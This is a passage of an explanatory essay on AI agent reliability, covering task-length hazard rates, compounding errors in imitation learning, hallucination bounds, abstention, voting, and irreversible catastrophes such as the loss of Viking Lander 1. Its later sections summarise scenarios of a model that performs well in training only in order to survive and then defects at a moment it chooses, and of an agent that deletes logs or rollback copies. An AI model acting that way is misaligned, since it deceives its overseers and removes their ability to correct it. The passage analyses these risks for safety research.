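The half-life is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that the agent completes half the time. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, estimates it by giving agents tasks of many lengths and fitting a curve to their success rates. With a constant hazard, the 80% horizon follows from the 50% horizon:

t₈₀ = h × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32h.

METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on its older set of tasks. With a constant hazard, the 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27 minutes, or 9% of the 50% horizon. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted similar curves to METR's newer release and also found a gap. For nine of the ten models with the longest horizons, the fitted 80% horizon was at most a quarter of the 50% horizon.

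The gap could mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on, for example because it might make most of its mistakes while working out what the user wants. Gus Hamilton fitted a curve that allows the hazard to change and found that it declined, which persuaded Ord to give up his original hypothesis that it was constant. Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents do better than his constant-hazard model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

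But the same curve can arise if the hazard is constant within every task and some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on half of all tasks and 20 hours on the other half. Its 50% horizon over the whole set is about 87 minutes, but its 80% horizon is about 14 minutes, one sixth as long. The agent fails most of the hard tasks early, and its success on the easy ones keeps the average up at greater lengths.

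Tasks seem to differ in difficulty. Khanal and colleagues cite a test of customer service tasks in which GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts, but on all eight of eight attempts for only 25% of tasks. If every task had been equally difficult, it would have succeeded all eight times on only 2%.

Errors in the estimates of human time could also make the 80% horizon look shorter than it is. If some tasks labelled as 15 minutes really take two hours, agents will fail more of the "short" tasks.

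Zhao proves that a curve like METR's can't distinguish between these explanations when the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon. The hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising. Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. With a constant hazard, two runs of a one-hour task carry as much risk as one run of a two-hour task, so an agent should complete both one-hour runs as often as it completes the single two-hour run. This holds even if tasks differ widely in difficulty, as long as the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. If the agent completes both one-hour runs more often, its hazard rises during a task.

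If the hazard were constant, the horizon for succeeding four times out of four would be a quarter of the horizon for succeeding once. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría (2026) in which it was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4, which points to a rising hazard. Zhao's own estimates also suggested a rising hazard for all five of the models with the longest horizons in the older data, and for three of the five such models in the newer data that had enough runs on separate occasions. When Zhao used every pair of runs but only tasks that people had been timed on, the evidence was not clear for any of the ten. No model in either release gave clear evidence of a falling hazard.

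These results don't prove that agents get worse as they work. The method treats a two-hour task as a longer version of a one-hour task, but two-hour tasks may contain harder steps. Settling the question would take experiments that stop the same task at different points. A user who needs 80% reliability can still rely on the lower horizon without knowing its cause, as long as their tasks resemble METR's.

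### Learning to imitate an expert

Self-conditioning resembles an older problem in imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's actions. If a car learns from recordings of a good driver, almost all its training examples come from the middle of the lane. If it drifts towards the kerb, it reaches a situation the driver never demonstrated, and it may keep making mistakes from there. Language models have a similar problem because they first learn from text that people wrote and then have to continue their own text.

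In the worst case, the number of errors grows with the square of the length of the task. Let ε be the chance of an error at each step while the car is where its teacher would have been, and let T be the number of steps. If the car leaves the teacher's path at step 1, all T steps may go wrong, and if it leaves at step 2, the remaining T − 1 may go wrong. Adding these up gives an expected number of errors of at most

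ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT²/2.

Suppose a car following its teacher's path has an error rate (ε) of 1 in 10,000 steps, and after its first error it makes another at every remaining step. It would average about 50 errors over a 1,000-step drive, compared with 0.1 if it always returned to the path straight after an error.

In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced a remedy called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The car drives itself, with the teacher making some of the decisions at first, and the teacher labels each situation the car reaches with the right action. Engineers add these examples to the training data, retrain the car, and repeat. The car gradually learns what to do near the kerb, and the bound on its errors falls from about εT² to about εT. The proof uses regret bounds from online learning, counting each round of driving and labelling as one decision.

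DAgger achieves this only if the teacher could recover from the learner's mistakes with few further errors. It also needs someone to label the situations the learner reaches with the correct action, so the learner has to make mistakes before anyone can show it how to recover. That is acceptable in a simulator, but on a public road the car might hit someone before it learns to recover.

Foster, Block and Misra qualified this comparison in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). They studied plain imitation with logarithmic loss, the measure that language models usually minimise in training. It penalises a learner for giving a low probability to the expert's action. They assumed that the learner can represent the expert's behaviour exactly. If the expert also follows one fixed rule that always gives the same action in the same situation, then for a given number of demonstrations the bound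 on the learner's loss grows only in proportion to T, as it does with DAgger. Longer demonstrations contain more examples, which helps offset the extra chances to go wrong.

Under these assumptions, methods like DAgger can't improve on plain imitation in general, although they can on some problems with more structure. The quadratic bound is therefore a worst case. But a learner often can't reproduce its expert exactly, for example because the driver sees things the car's cameras miss. Foster and colleagues' guarantee then doesn't apply in the same form, so corrections from the situations the learner itself reaches may still be worth collecting.

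## How far can a generative model's error rate be lowered?

A long task needs a very low error rate at every step, and better training alone can't always achieve it. Even a language model trained on error-free text would make some false statements. Developers can keep some of these errors from reaching users by letting the model decline to answer, or by repeating and checking its work.

### Why error-free training text still leads to errors

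A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model, such as a citation of a court case that never happened. The tendency to hallucinate starts in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. A good predictor should assign a high probability to "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna", which is useful on a phone keyboard. But if the same model states what a real person had for lunch last Tuesday, the statement will almost certainly be false.

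*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) distinguishes systematic facts, such as the answer to a sum, from arbitrary ones, such as a stranger's birthday. A model can learn the rules of addition from examples, but no rule would let it work out a birthday that the training text never mentions.

A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how many such facts are missing. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays a million times, and 200,000 of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. If someone removed one mention at random, there would be a 20% chance that the rest of the text didn't contain that birthday. A mention in new text is almost like the removed one, so about 20% of new mentions will be of birthdays that aren't in the training text.

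A calibrated model's probabilities match how often things happen, like those of a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain on days of which 30% turn out wet. If 20% of the birthday statements in real text are new, a calibrated model will also make new birthday statements about 20% of the time. It has to guess the dates, so nearly all of these statements are false. Kalai and Vempala prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

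hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. The facts seen once are only a way of counting the unseen ones, and a model may well remember a birthday that it saw once.

The bound works best for facts with very many false alternatives, such as who ate what, where and why. A birthday has only 364 false alternatives, so the bound's third term is 82% and the bound is useless. The proof also assumes that statements missing from the training text are, on average, equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the proof also needs an assumption about how probable the different facts are. Without it, the bound becomes useless once the training set is too large compared with the number of unseen statements.

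Book and article titles usually appear many times in training text, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent references. They suggest other causes, such as a model's limited capacity to store its training data.

### Writing and judging

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to errors of every kind. They compare writing valid text with the simpler task of judging whether a given text is valid. In their imaginary test, half of the texts are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can take this test if it accepts a text whenever its probability of writing that text is greater than 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. They prove that

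error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ.

V is the number of valid texts, and δ (delta) measures miscalibration, the gap between how often the model generates texts it would classify as valid and how often those texts occur in real text.

The proof considers wrongly accepted errors and wrongly rejected valid texts separately. If E is the number of possible errors, each error that the model accepts has a probability above 1/E, so a model that accepts 10% of all possible errors must write errors at least 10% of the time. Suppose the valid texts it rejects make up 10% of real text. If the model is calibrated, about 10% of its output must also be texts it would reject. Few of these can be valid, because each valid one has a probability of at most 1/E, so nearly all are errors. Adding the two shares gives twice the misclassification rate, because each kind of text makes up half of the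 test.

For example, suppose a model has never seen the birthdays of 1,000 people and gives every date the same probability. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. The model gives each a probability of 1 in 365,000, just below the threshold, so it rejects them all and misclassifies half of the test. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and guessing at random among 365 dates is wrong 99.7% of the time.

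For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues also improve on the 2023 bound. The term that was 82% for birthdays falls to about 0.5%, and the new bound also covers questions and training text that includes "I don't know". If 20% of 100 million training examples are birthdays that appear only once, the model's error rate is at least about 18%, minus any miscalibration. With only 10,000 examples, another term subtracted in the formula grows to 90%, so the bound falls below zero and places no limit on the error rate.

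Other errors come from a weak model and can disappear with a better one. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Reasoning would not, however, have enabled it to work out a person's unlisted birthday.

These bounds apply to calibrated models that have only been through pretraining. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, because a model that is systematically too confident could predict text better by lowering its probabilities. Later training can undo this, and GPT-4 was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning. A program that answers only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know", would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* therefore concludes that hallucinations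 are not inevitable, although accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer.

### When should a model decline to answer?

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. For a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, and for 0.99 it is 99.

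How confident a model should be before it answers depends on how much an error would lose. If a wrong answer loses L times as much as a right one gains, the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds L/(1 + L). For example, a right answer about a drug dose might save a nurse $1 worth of time, while a wrong one costs $10,000 on average. The model should then answer only if it is more than 99.99% confident. This threshold is lower when declining to answer also loses money. If a right answer earns a shop $1, a wrong one loses it $9, and declining loses it $2 because some customers leave, the threshold falls from 90% to 70%.

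Most tests of language models reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, so a developer who compared only accuracy would choose o4-mini. But o4-mini got more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

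Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined if they didn't. This reduced errors but also accuracy, because it threw away some right answers. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. (With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining.)

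Without the remedy, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by declining every question. With a penalty of 9, a negative score means that less than 90% of the answers a model gave were right. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough to avoid these negative scores.

The company Artificial Analysis regularly measures how often models answer wrongly and how often they decline. In early November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model on its test of factual recall, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, answering 68% of questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it got about 22% wrong and declined or only partly answered about 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54. It gave wrong answers to only 11% of the questions it didn't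 get right, so it got about 59% of all questions right and about 5% wrong.

The table shows roughly what each model's answers would score under different penalties.

| Points lost per wrong answer | Confidence threshold | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 50% | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 75% | 2 | 45 |
| 9 | 90% | −130 | 18 |

Claude Fable 5.1 is the better of the two models if errors are harmless, but much worse if they do serious harm. Either model might decline to answer more often if its instructions stated a high penalty for errors. The error rates are probably worse than in everyday use, because Artificial Analysis has removed questions that had become too easy.

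Models have improved quickly on this measure. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of the first 40 models scored above zero on the original version of the test, and the best scored 13. By April 2026, the best net score was 33. But higher accuracy didn't always mean fewer errors. The most accurate model that month, GPT-5.5, got 57% of questions right and about 37% wrong.

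A model with little factual knowledge can also have a low hallucination rate. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters.

### Asking more than once

If a model sometimes makes random slips, a developer can ask it the same question several times and take the most common answer. Suppose each answer to a yes-or-no question has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A majority of five is wrong only if at least three are wrong:

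10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

With eleven answers, the error rate falls to about 0.03%. Voting can help even more when many wrong answers are possible, because the wrong votes may be split among them.

Voting lowers accuracy on questions the model usually gets wrong. If each answer to a yes-or-no question has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time. Voting also can't fix an error the model makes every time. Suppose a model always fails on 2% of questions and makes random slips on the rest, for an overall error rate of 10%. A majority of five reduces that rate to about 2.5%, but no number of votes can bring it below 2%.

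Arbuzov and colleagues link this to the difference between reasoning and knowledge. Reasoning errors tend to vary from one attempt to the next, while a model that lacks a fact may give the same wrong answer each time. They cite an experiment in which voting raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. But they cannot tell in advance whether the errors on a new task will be random or systematic.

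### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Models that try to write out the whole solution in one go start to fail at around six disks, or 63 moves.

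The researchers used a separate call to the language model GPT-4.1 mini for each move. Each call received the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated each call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other.

If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the winning answer is right with probability

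1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If each vote is right 99% of the time, a one-vote lead gives odds of 99 to 1 that the leading answer is right, a two-vote lead gives 99² to 1, and so on. The table applies this to the whole puzzle, assuming independent errors.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of an error per step | Expected errors in the whole task | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically zero |
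| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.011 | 0.99 |

Raising the required lead by one vote makes an error about 99 times less likely, so the lead needed grows only slowly with the length of the task. With a lead of five votes (k = 5), the same model would have about a 90% chance of completing a billion steps.

This requires voting on each move. If one call had to produce 500 moves at 99% accuracy per move, fewer than 1% of calls would get every move right, and the system would need many calls to find even a few matching correct answers.

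The system also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens and asked the model again. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones, because the model tended to repeat itself once its reasoning had gone wrong. Badly formatted answers were also more likely to be wrong. With these filters and k = 3, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly in a single run.

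### Why this puzzle suits voting

Each move in the puzzle has one right answer, so a program can count votes by checking whether answers match exactly. Each new call to the model needs only a short description of the position, and the strategy is known in advance. The steps are similar, and the researchers knew every correct move, so they could measure the error rate beforehand. A simple program could solve the puzzle, but they wanted to study how reliably a language model can carry out instructions.

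Writing a large program has few of these advantages. Nobody supplies the right division into steps, two correct pieces of code may look completely different, and a bad early decision may not show until much later. Meyerson and colleagues tried a more general version in which the model also decided how to divide the work. It multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers with 95% accuracy, but each multiplication still has a single right answer.

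Correlated errors are the main threat to the method. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of getting one step right and otherwise always makes the same mistake. With k = 3, the system gets that step right 23% of the time, so it completes the whole task at most 23% of the time. Raising k to 10 lowers both figures to less than 2%.

The researchers looked for such steps before the full run. In two runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, the model never failed twice on the same one. This was encouraging but couldn't rule out rare problems. If the model always failed on one step in 10,000, a sample of that size would miss every such step about 37% of the time, and the full puzzle would contain about 100 of them.

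The full run contained some correlated errors. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. The researchers found many more such steps when they counted overlong answers and repaired badly formatted ones, and fewer when they discarded these answers.

One step needed 18 votes. Some calls misidentified the top disk on a peg and proposed an illegal move. The two wrong answers printed in the paper propose the same move but give different resulting positions, so the system counted them as different candidates. The right answer eventually won, but the researchers don't know why a few steps were so much harder than others. They suggest rewording the question between votes or using different models, so that one misleading prompt doesn't affect every vote.

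### Can a model correct its own answers?

A model can also review and revise its answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) reported that models often became less accurate when they reviewed their own reasoning without outside information. Some earlier successes had depended on using the correct answers to decide when to stop revising.

A model that is usually right can lower its accuracy by reviewing its own answers, because it has many more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. If its review fixes 30% of the wrong answers and spoils 5% of the right ones, it gains 30 right answers and loses 45.

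More recent results are mixed. Training models to reason before answering seems to help them avoid some mistakes, such as miscounting letters and the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found. But asking models without this training to check their own answers didn't fully prevent self-conditioning. In the SimpleQA experiment, comparing two of its own answers helped a model decide when to decline, which is easier than finding the right answer. A model may be better at recognizing a doubtful answer than at correcting it.

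Outside checks can add information the model lacks. Running a program shows whether it crashes, and a test shows whether it gives the expected result in a particular case. A proof checker, which verifies each step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, can reject a faulty proof however convincing it looks. But a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested case, and a valid proof is little use if the formal statement differs from what the user meant. Kalai and colleagues note that web search reduces hallucinations, but that it may find nothing and doesn't help with mistakes like miscounting letters.

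How much users can trust an answer that passes a check depends on both the check and the difficulty of the question. Suppose a check accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones.

| Model's chance of being right | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Errors among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72% | 1% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 9% | 4.5% | 33% |
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 100% |

The last row shows a problem for any system that retries until an answer passes. On a question the model can't answer, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 50 attempts will produce a wrong answer that passes the check. More retries don't make an accepted answer more reliable, but a better model or a stricter check can. A stricter check may also reject more right answers, so the system would need more attempts for each answer it accepts.

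### One success or every success

Researchers often report the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which they call pass@k. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, this chance is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

while the chance that all k attempts succeed is pᵏ. For a model that succeeds 60% of the time, eight attempts give a 99.9% chance of at least one success but only a 1.7% chance of eight.

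Pass@k is the relevant measure if wrong attempts are harmless and someone can reliably identify a correct one. A mathematician with a proof checker may need only one valid proof in 1,000 attempts. A customer service agent has to handle every customer properly, so its operator needs to know how often all of its attempts succeed.

Neither formula is reliable when tasks differ in difficulty. Liu and colleagues tested eight models on pairs of mathematics problems, counting an attempt as a success only if it solved both. On average, 8.2% of single attempts succeeded. If every pair had been equally difficult for every model, at least one of 32 attempts would have succeeded about 93% of the time. The actual figure was 33%, even though seven of the eight models had 128 attempts. Differences in how the researchers sampled single and repeated attempts may explain some of the gap, but its size suggests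 that many pairs were almost impossible for the models. Easy tasks can make the chance that all attempts succeed much higher than pᵏ, as in the customer service test of GPT-4o.

Checking intermediate results can make repeated attempts more useful. Suppose a task has two parts and a model solves each 30% of the time. In ten attempts, it has a 61% chance of solving both parts in the same attempt. If the system can recognise a correct solution to either part and keep it, the chance of having both after ten attempts rises to 94%.

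If a system must never fail, its developer can't rely on the best of several attempts unless a check stops the bad ones from doing harm.

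## Why does correction fail when one error can be catastrophic?

Retraining, rollback and voting make errors rarer, but some still get through. If a single error can destroy what the system was supposed to protect, learning from it may come too late to help.

### A bound larger than everything at stake

Regret bounds can remain true when errors are catastrophic, but they are no longer useful. Christiano's low-stakes bound limits the total loss to about ρk√T, where ρ is the largest possible loss from one decision, k is the latency and T is the number of decisions. He notes in *Low-stakes alignment* that the bound is meaningful only when ρk is small compared with the total value at stake.

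Suppose a trading program could lose all of a $10 billion fund in one decision, and the fund's engineers correct it after every decision, so k is 1. The bound is $10 billion after one decision and $1 trillion after 10,000 decisions. The fund has only $10 billion to lose, so the bound doesn't exclude any possible loss.

As before, the bound becomes useful if the system runs long enough. If each good decision earned the fund $1, its earnings would exceed the bound only after 100 quintillion decisions, which would take about 680 million years at 400 million decisions a day. The calculation also assumes the fund could keep trading after losing $10 billion.

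Mistake bounds also assume that the learner survives each mistake and can learn from it. With a million hypotheses, the halving algorithm makes at most 19 mistakes. If each mistake had a 10% chance of being fatal, a learner that needed all 19 would have only a 14% chance of surviving them. If every mistake were fatal, the learner would never get to use a correction.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell trace the problem to an assumption behind nearly all learning theory, that no single mistake does too much harm. Standard online learning assumes that the learner's actions have no permanent effect on its surroundings. Online reinforcement learning allows permanent effects in principle, but its theorems typically assume that every effect is reversible or that the learner starts afresh on each attempt. A robot learning to walk in a laboratory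 can start afresh because a technician picks it up when it falls, but a robot learning to walk along a cliff cannot. Christiano's bound includes irreversible effects in ρ, which is why ρ can be as large as everything at stake.

### Risks that multiply

The harm from small errors adds up, but a system has to avoid catastrophe at every step, so its chances of survival multiply. Plaut and colleagues therefore score each step by the probability of avoiding catastrophe there, given that none has happened so far. The product of these scores is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether, even if the risks at different steps are related.

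If a system takes a one-in-a-million risk a million times, its chance of survival is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37,

so the chance of catastrophe is about 63%. To keep that chance to 1%, the risk per decision would have to be about one in 100 million. For a service that makes 400 million decisions a day for ten years, it would have to be about one in 145 trillion. The same formula gives the chance that a language model completes a long task without an error, but a user can run a failed task again.

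An average can hide this kind of risk. Suppose 1,000 gamblers each start with $100 and bet everything they have, ten times in a row, on a game that doubles their money 60% of the time. On average they end up with $619 each, but about 994 of them have nothing and the other six have $102,400 each. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* likens one-attempt projects to gambler's ruin, in which a gambler loses everything and can't bet again.

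A system that learns may become safer as it goes along, but its risk has to fall fast enough. Suppose the risk at step t is 1/t, starting from step 2. The chance of surviving to step T is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (T − 1)/T = 1/T,

because everything cancels except the first 1 and the last T. If the risk at step t is 1/t² instead, the chance is (T + 1)/(2T), which never falls below one half.

| Last step (T) | Average risk per step, if risk is 1/t | Chance of survival | Average risk per step, if risk is 1/t² | Chance of survival |
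|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 10% | 6.1% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 0.65% | 0.1% | 0.064% | 50.05% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0013% | 0.0001% | 0.00006% | 50.00005% |

The average risk per step tends to zero whether the risk at step t is 1/t or 1/t², but with 1/t the chance of survival also tends to zero. Starting from t = 2, risks of 1/t add up to about 6.5 by step 1,000 and 13.4 by step one million, and the total grows without limit, whereas risks of 1/t² never add up to more than 0.65. As long as no single step is certain to be fatal, the long-run chance of survival stays above zero exactly when the risks add up to a finite total.

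The goal in standard online learning is only for the average regret per step to approach zero, so total regret can grow like √T over T steps. If "regret" meant the added risk of catastrophe, this would allow an average risk of 1% per step over 10,000 steps, and the chance of survival would be practically zero. Plaut and colleagues therefore aim for the total chance of catastrophe, beyond what a mentor would have caused, to approach zero.

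They raise a similar point about earlier work that multiplied the scores but judged learners by their geometric mean, a kind of average. With a risk of 1/t, the geometric mean of the survival chances over the first 1,000 steps is 99.3%, but the chance of surviving all of them is 0.1%.

If the risk at step t is 1/t², most of the danger comes early. The risk is 25% at step 2, but a system that has survived step 10 has about a 9% chance of ever failing. If the developer could run the first 999 steps in a perfectly realistic simulator, the chance of a catastrophe in real use would be 0.1%, however long the system ran. With a risk of 1/t, the same simulation would only delay a catastrophe, and the chance of survival would fall to one half by about step 2,000.

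A developer can't easily tell which of these cases applies. Plaut and colleagues note that people observe whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was, though they may notice some close calls. A system with a constant risk of one in 100,000 per decision would still have a 90% chance of making 10,000 decisions safely. Its record would then look the same as that of a system with no risk.

### Errors at the worst possible time

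These bounds limit only the total, so a learner can fail on the decisions that matter, like Christiano's predictor that excels at trivia. Suppose an AI adviser answers 10,000 questions a year, ten of them important. A human expert would get 90% of each kind right, or 9,000 in total. If the adviser gets 95% of the trivial questions right and all ten important ones wrong, it still gets more right than the expert, about 9,490.

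A person who used the adviser's answers on trivia but ignored them on the important questions would score about nine points more. Christiano proposes comparing the predictor with simple modifications of it, so his test would reveal the problem.

But a regret guarantee still allows a learner that chooses between two policies over 10,000 decisions to fall about 59 points behind the better one, by the earlier formula for choosing among hypotheses. The learner could fail all ten important questions and still satisfy the guarantee. Making each important question worth 1,000 points wouldn't help, because ρ would rise from 1 to 1,000 and the permitted shortfall would rise to about 59,000 points, while the ten questions are worth only 10,000 in total. A separate guarantee for the important questions would allow about two extra errors, but someone would have to identify those questions in advance,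 and even two errors might be too many.

Errors can also cluster on important decisions for ordinary reasons. A program that controls an electricity grid might make one decision an hour, or 8,760 a year, with ten of them during severe storms. Such storms are rare, so the program has few examples to learn from, and they are also when a wrong decision is most likely to cause a blackout. If the program failed in all ten storm hours and at no other time, its error rate would be about 0.1%.

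In *Handling adversarial errors*, Christiano also described two ways in which a learner might fail at the worst time because of how it chooses its actions. In one, training resembles evolution in that it tries many models and keeps those that perform well. A model might perform well because it does the task as intended, or because it aims to survive and recognises that performing well will help it do so. Both kinds of model would behave alike during training, but the second might suddenly behave differently once training ended or once it found another way to survive, and it might time the change to its advantage.

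He compares this with aliens who breed humans to solve puzzles by putting them in a world where they can have a child only after solving one. The humans would come to care about many things besides puzzles. If they discovered that the aliens used their answers in the outside world, they might deliberately give a wrong answer that helped them escape.

In the other scenario, a learner gives each hypothesis a probability and updates it as evidence arrives. One hypothesis is that the world is a computer simulation that will soon stop or change its rules. Until then, this hypothesis makes the same predictions as the ordinary view, so almost no evidence counts against it. A learner that gave it substantial probability might act strangely just before the predicted change.

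Each time the predicted change didn't come, the learner would lower the probability of that hypothesis, so it could act strangely only a limited number of times. Suppose it starts by giving the ordinary view a probability of one in 1,000, and acts strangely only when it thinks a change is more likely than not. Each failed prediction then at least doubles the probability of the ordinary view, so the learner can act strangely at most nine times. Nine strange decisions would do little harm in a film recommender, but even one might be catastrophic in a program that runs a power station.

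Christiano called both scenarios "somewhat outlandish" and said he didn't know whether anything like them could happen, or whether only outlandish scenarios could produce such errors. He still thought it was worth designing systems to withstand a few errors at the worst possible moments, because such a design would also cover problems nobody had anticipated. The alternatives he saw were to give up supervised learning, which works very well in practice, or to understand it well enough to control when errors happen, which might be impossible.

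His follow-up, *Handling errors with arguments*, proposes having several AI systems compete under a human overseer. His argument for this still assumes that the systems satisfy a suitable online guarantee. A design that tolerates a few bad outputs is useful only if the overseer can still respond after the first one.

### How NASA lost Viking 1

Some errors disable the means of correcting them. Viking Lander 1 reached the surface of Mars in July 1976 for a mission that NASA expected to last 90 days, and it was still sending pictures and weather data in 1982. Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, describes how NASA lost contact with the lander.

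One of the lander's two radio receivers had failed, and the other worked only through the main antenna. Messages in both directions therefore depended on a stored program that kept this antenna pointing at Earth. In case the second receiver also failed, engineers had sent the lander a program in January 1982 that would make it transmit automatically if it received nothing for about two months, but it would transmit through the same antenna.

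The batteries were also wearing out, so on 19 November 1982 engineers sent new instructions for charging them. The lander did not reply. The team first suspected that low voltage had tripped a switch, so it sent commands to close the switch and recharge the batteries. By 26 November, engineers had discovered that the new instructions had overwritten the numbers used to point the antenna, so the lander was presumably using battery settings to aim it.

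The engineers worked out where the antenna was likely to be pointing and kept sending commands until February, including 312 during one session. In December they realised they had left a required sequence out of three earlier transmissions, so those could not have worked. They also listened on 11 February 1983, by which time the lander should have transmitted automatically, but heard nothing.

Mudgway dates the end of the mission to March. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory announced in April that it could not restore contact, although its *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) also mentions plans to listen again in May.

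The overwritten numbers are the most likely cause of the silence, but nobody could confirm this without contacting the lander. Engineers calculated that their commands should have been strong enough to reach it even with its antenna pointing the wrong way, and they considered several other faults.

Engineers meant the update to prolong the lander's life. But after the first receiver failed, any command that accidentally moved the antenna could end the mission, so even a routine update had very high stakes. In Christiano's bound, the latency k is a fixed number. If an error cuts off all later corrections, both k and the bound become infinite.

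According to *Phobos 1 lost*, the Soviet Union lost a Mars probe in a similar way. A typing error turned a routine command into one that shut down the system controlling the probe's orientation, so the probe could no longer point its antenna at Earth.

*Irretrievability* uses the Viking case to argue that remote software updates did not make the lander like a car that a mechanic can walk over to and repair. Engineers could use them to fix many faults from Earth, but a fault in the update system itself left them with a broken machine on another planet.

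### Learning systems that break their own correction

In *Low-stakes alignment*, Christiano's definition of a low-stakes setting requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt the training process or take control of resources from people. If they try, developers can keep collecting data and retraining, so the systems' behaviour changes before anything irreversible happens. The definition excludes a model whose first serious error is to stop the retraining, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

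An AI model can damage the tools used to correct it by accident. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its servers and asks it to free some disk space. If the agent deletes the logs, engineers may not discover its other mistakes. If it deletes the previous version of its own model, they can't roll it back. If it damages the program that installs updates, they can't use that program to send a repair. Engineers can usually recover from these errors by hand, because they can still reach the machines and may have copies elsewhere.

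In a mild form of this problem, retraining couldn't discourage Cursor's coding model Composer from issuing broken commands because those commands never reached the training data. Cursor could fix this because its engineers still controlled the training process. The potential harm is much greater when an agent has access to the system it works on, the backups and the tools for correcting the agent itself.

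### Irreparable for whom?

A loss can be final for one person or organisation while others recover and learn from it.

| Error | What nobody can restore | Who can still learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| An AI trader bankrupts a firm | The firm | Other firms and regulators |
| An AI system recommends a fatal dose | The patient's life | The hospital and the developer |
| An update silences a Mars lander | The rest of its mission | The space agency |
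| A disaster kills everyone | Humanity | Nobody |

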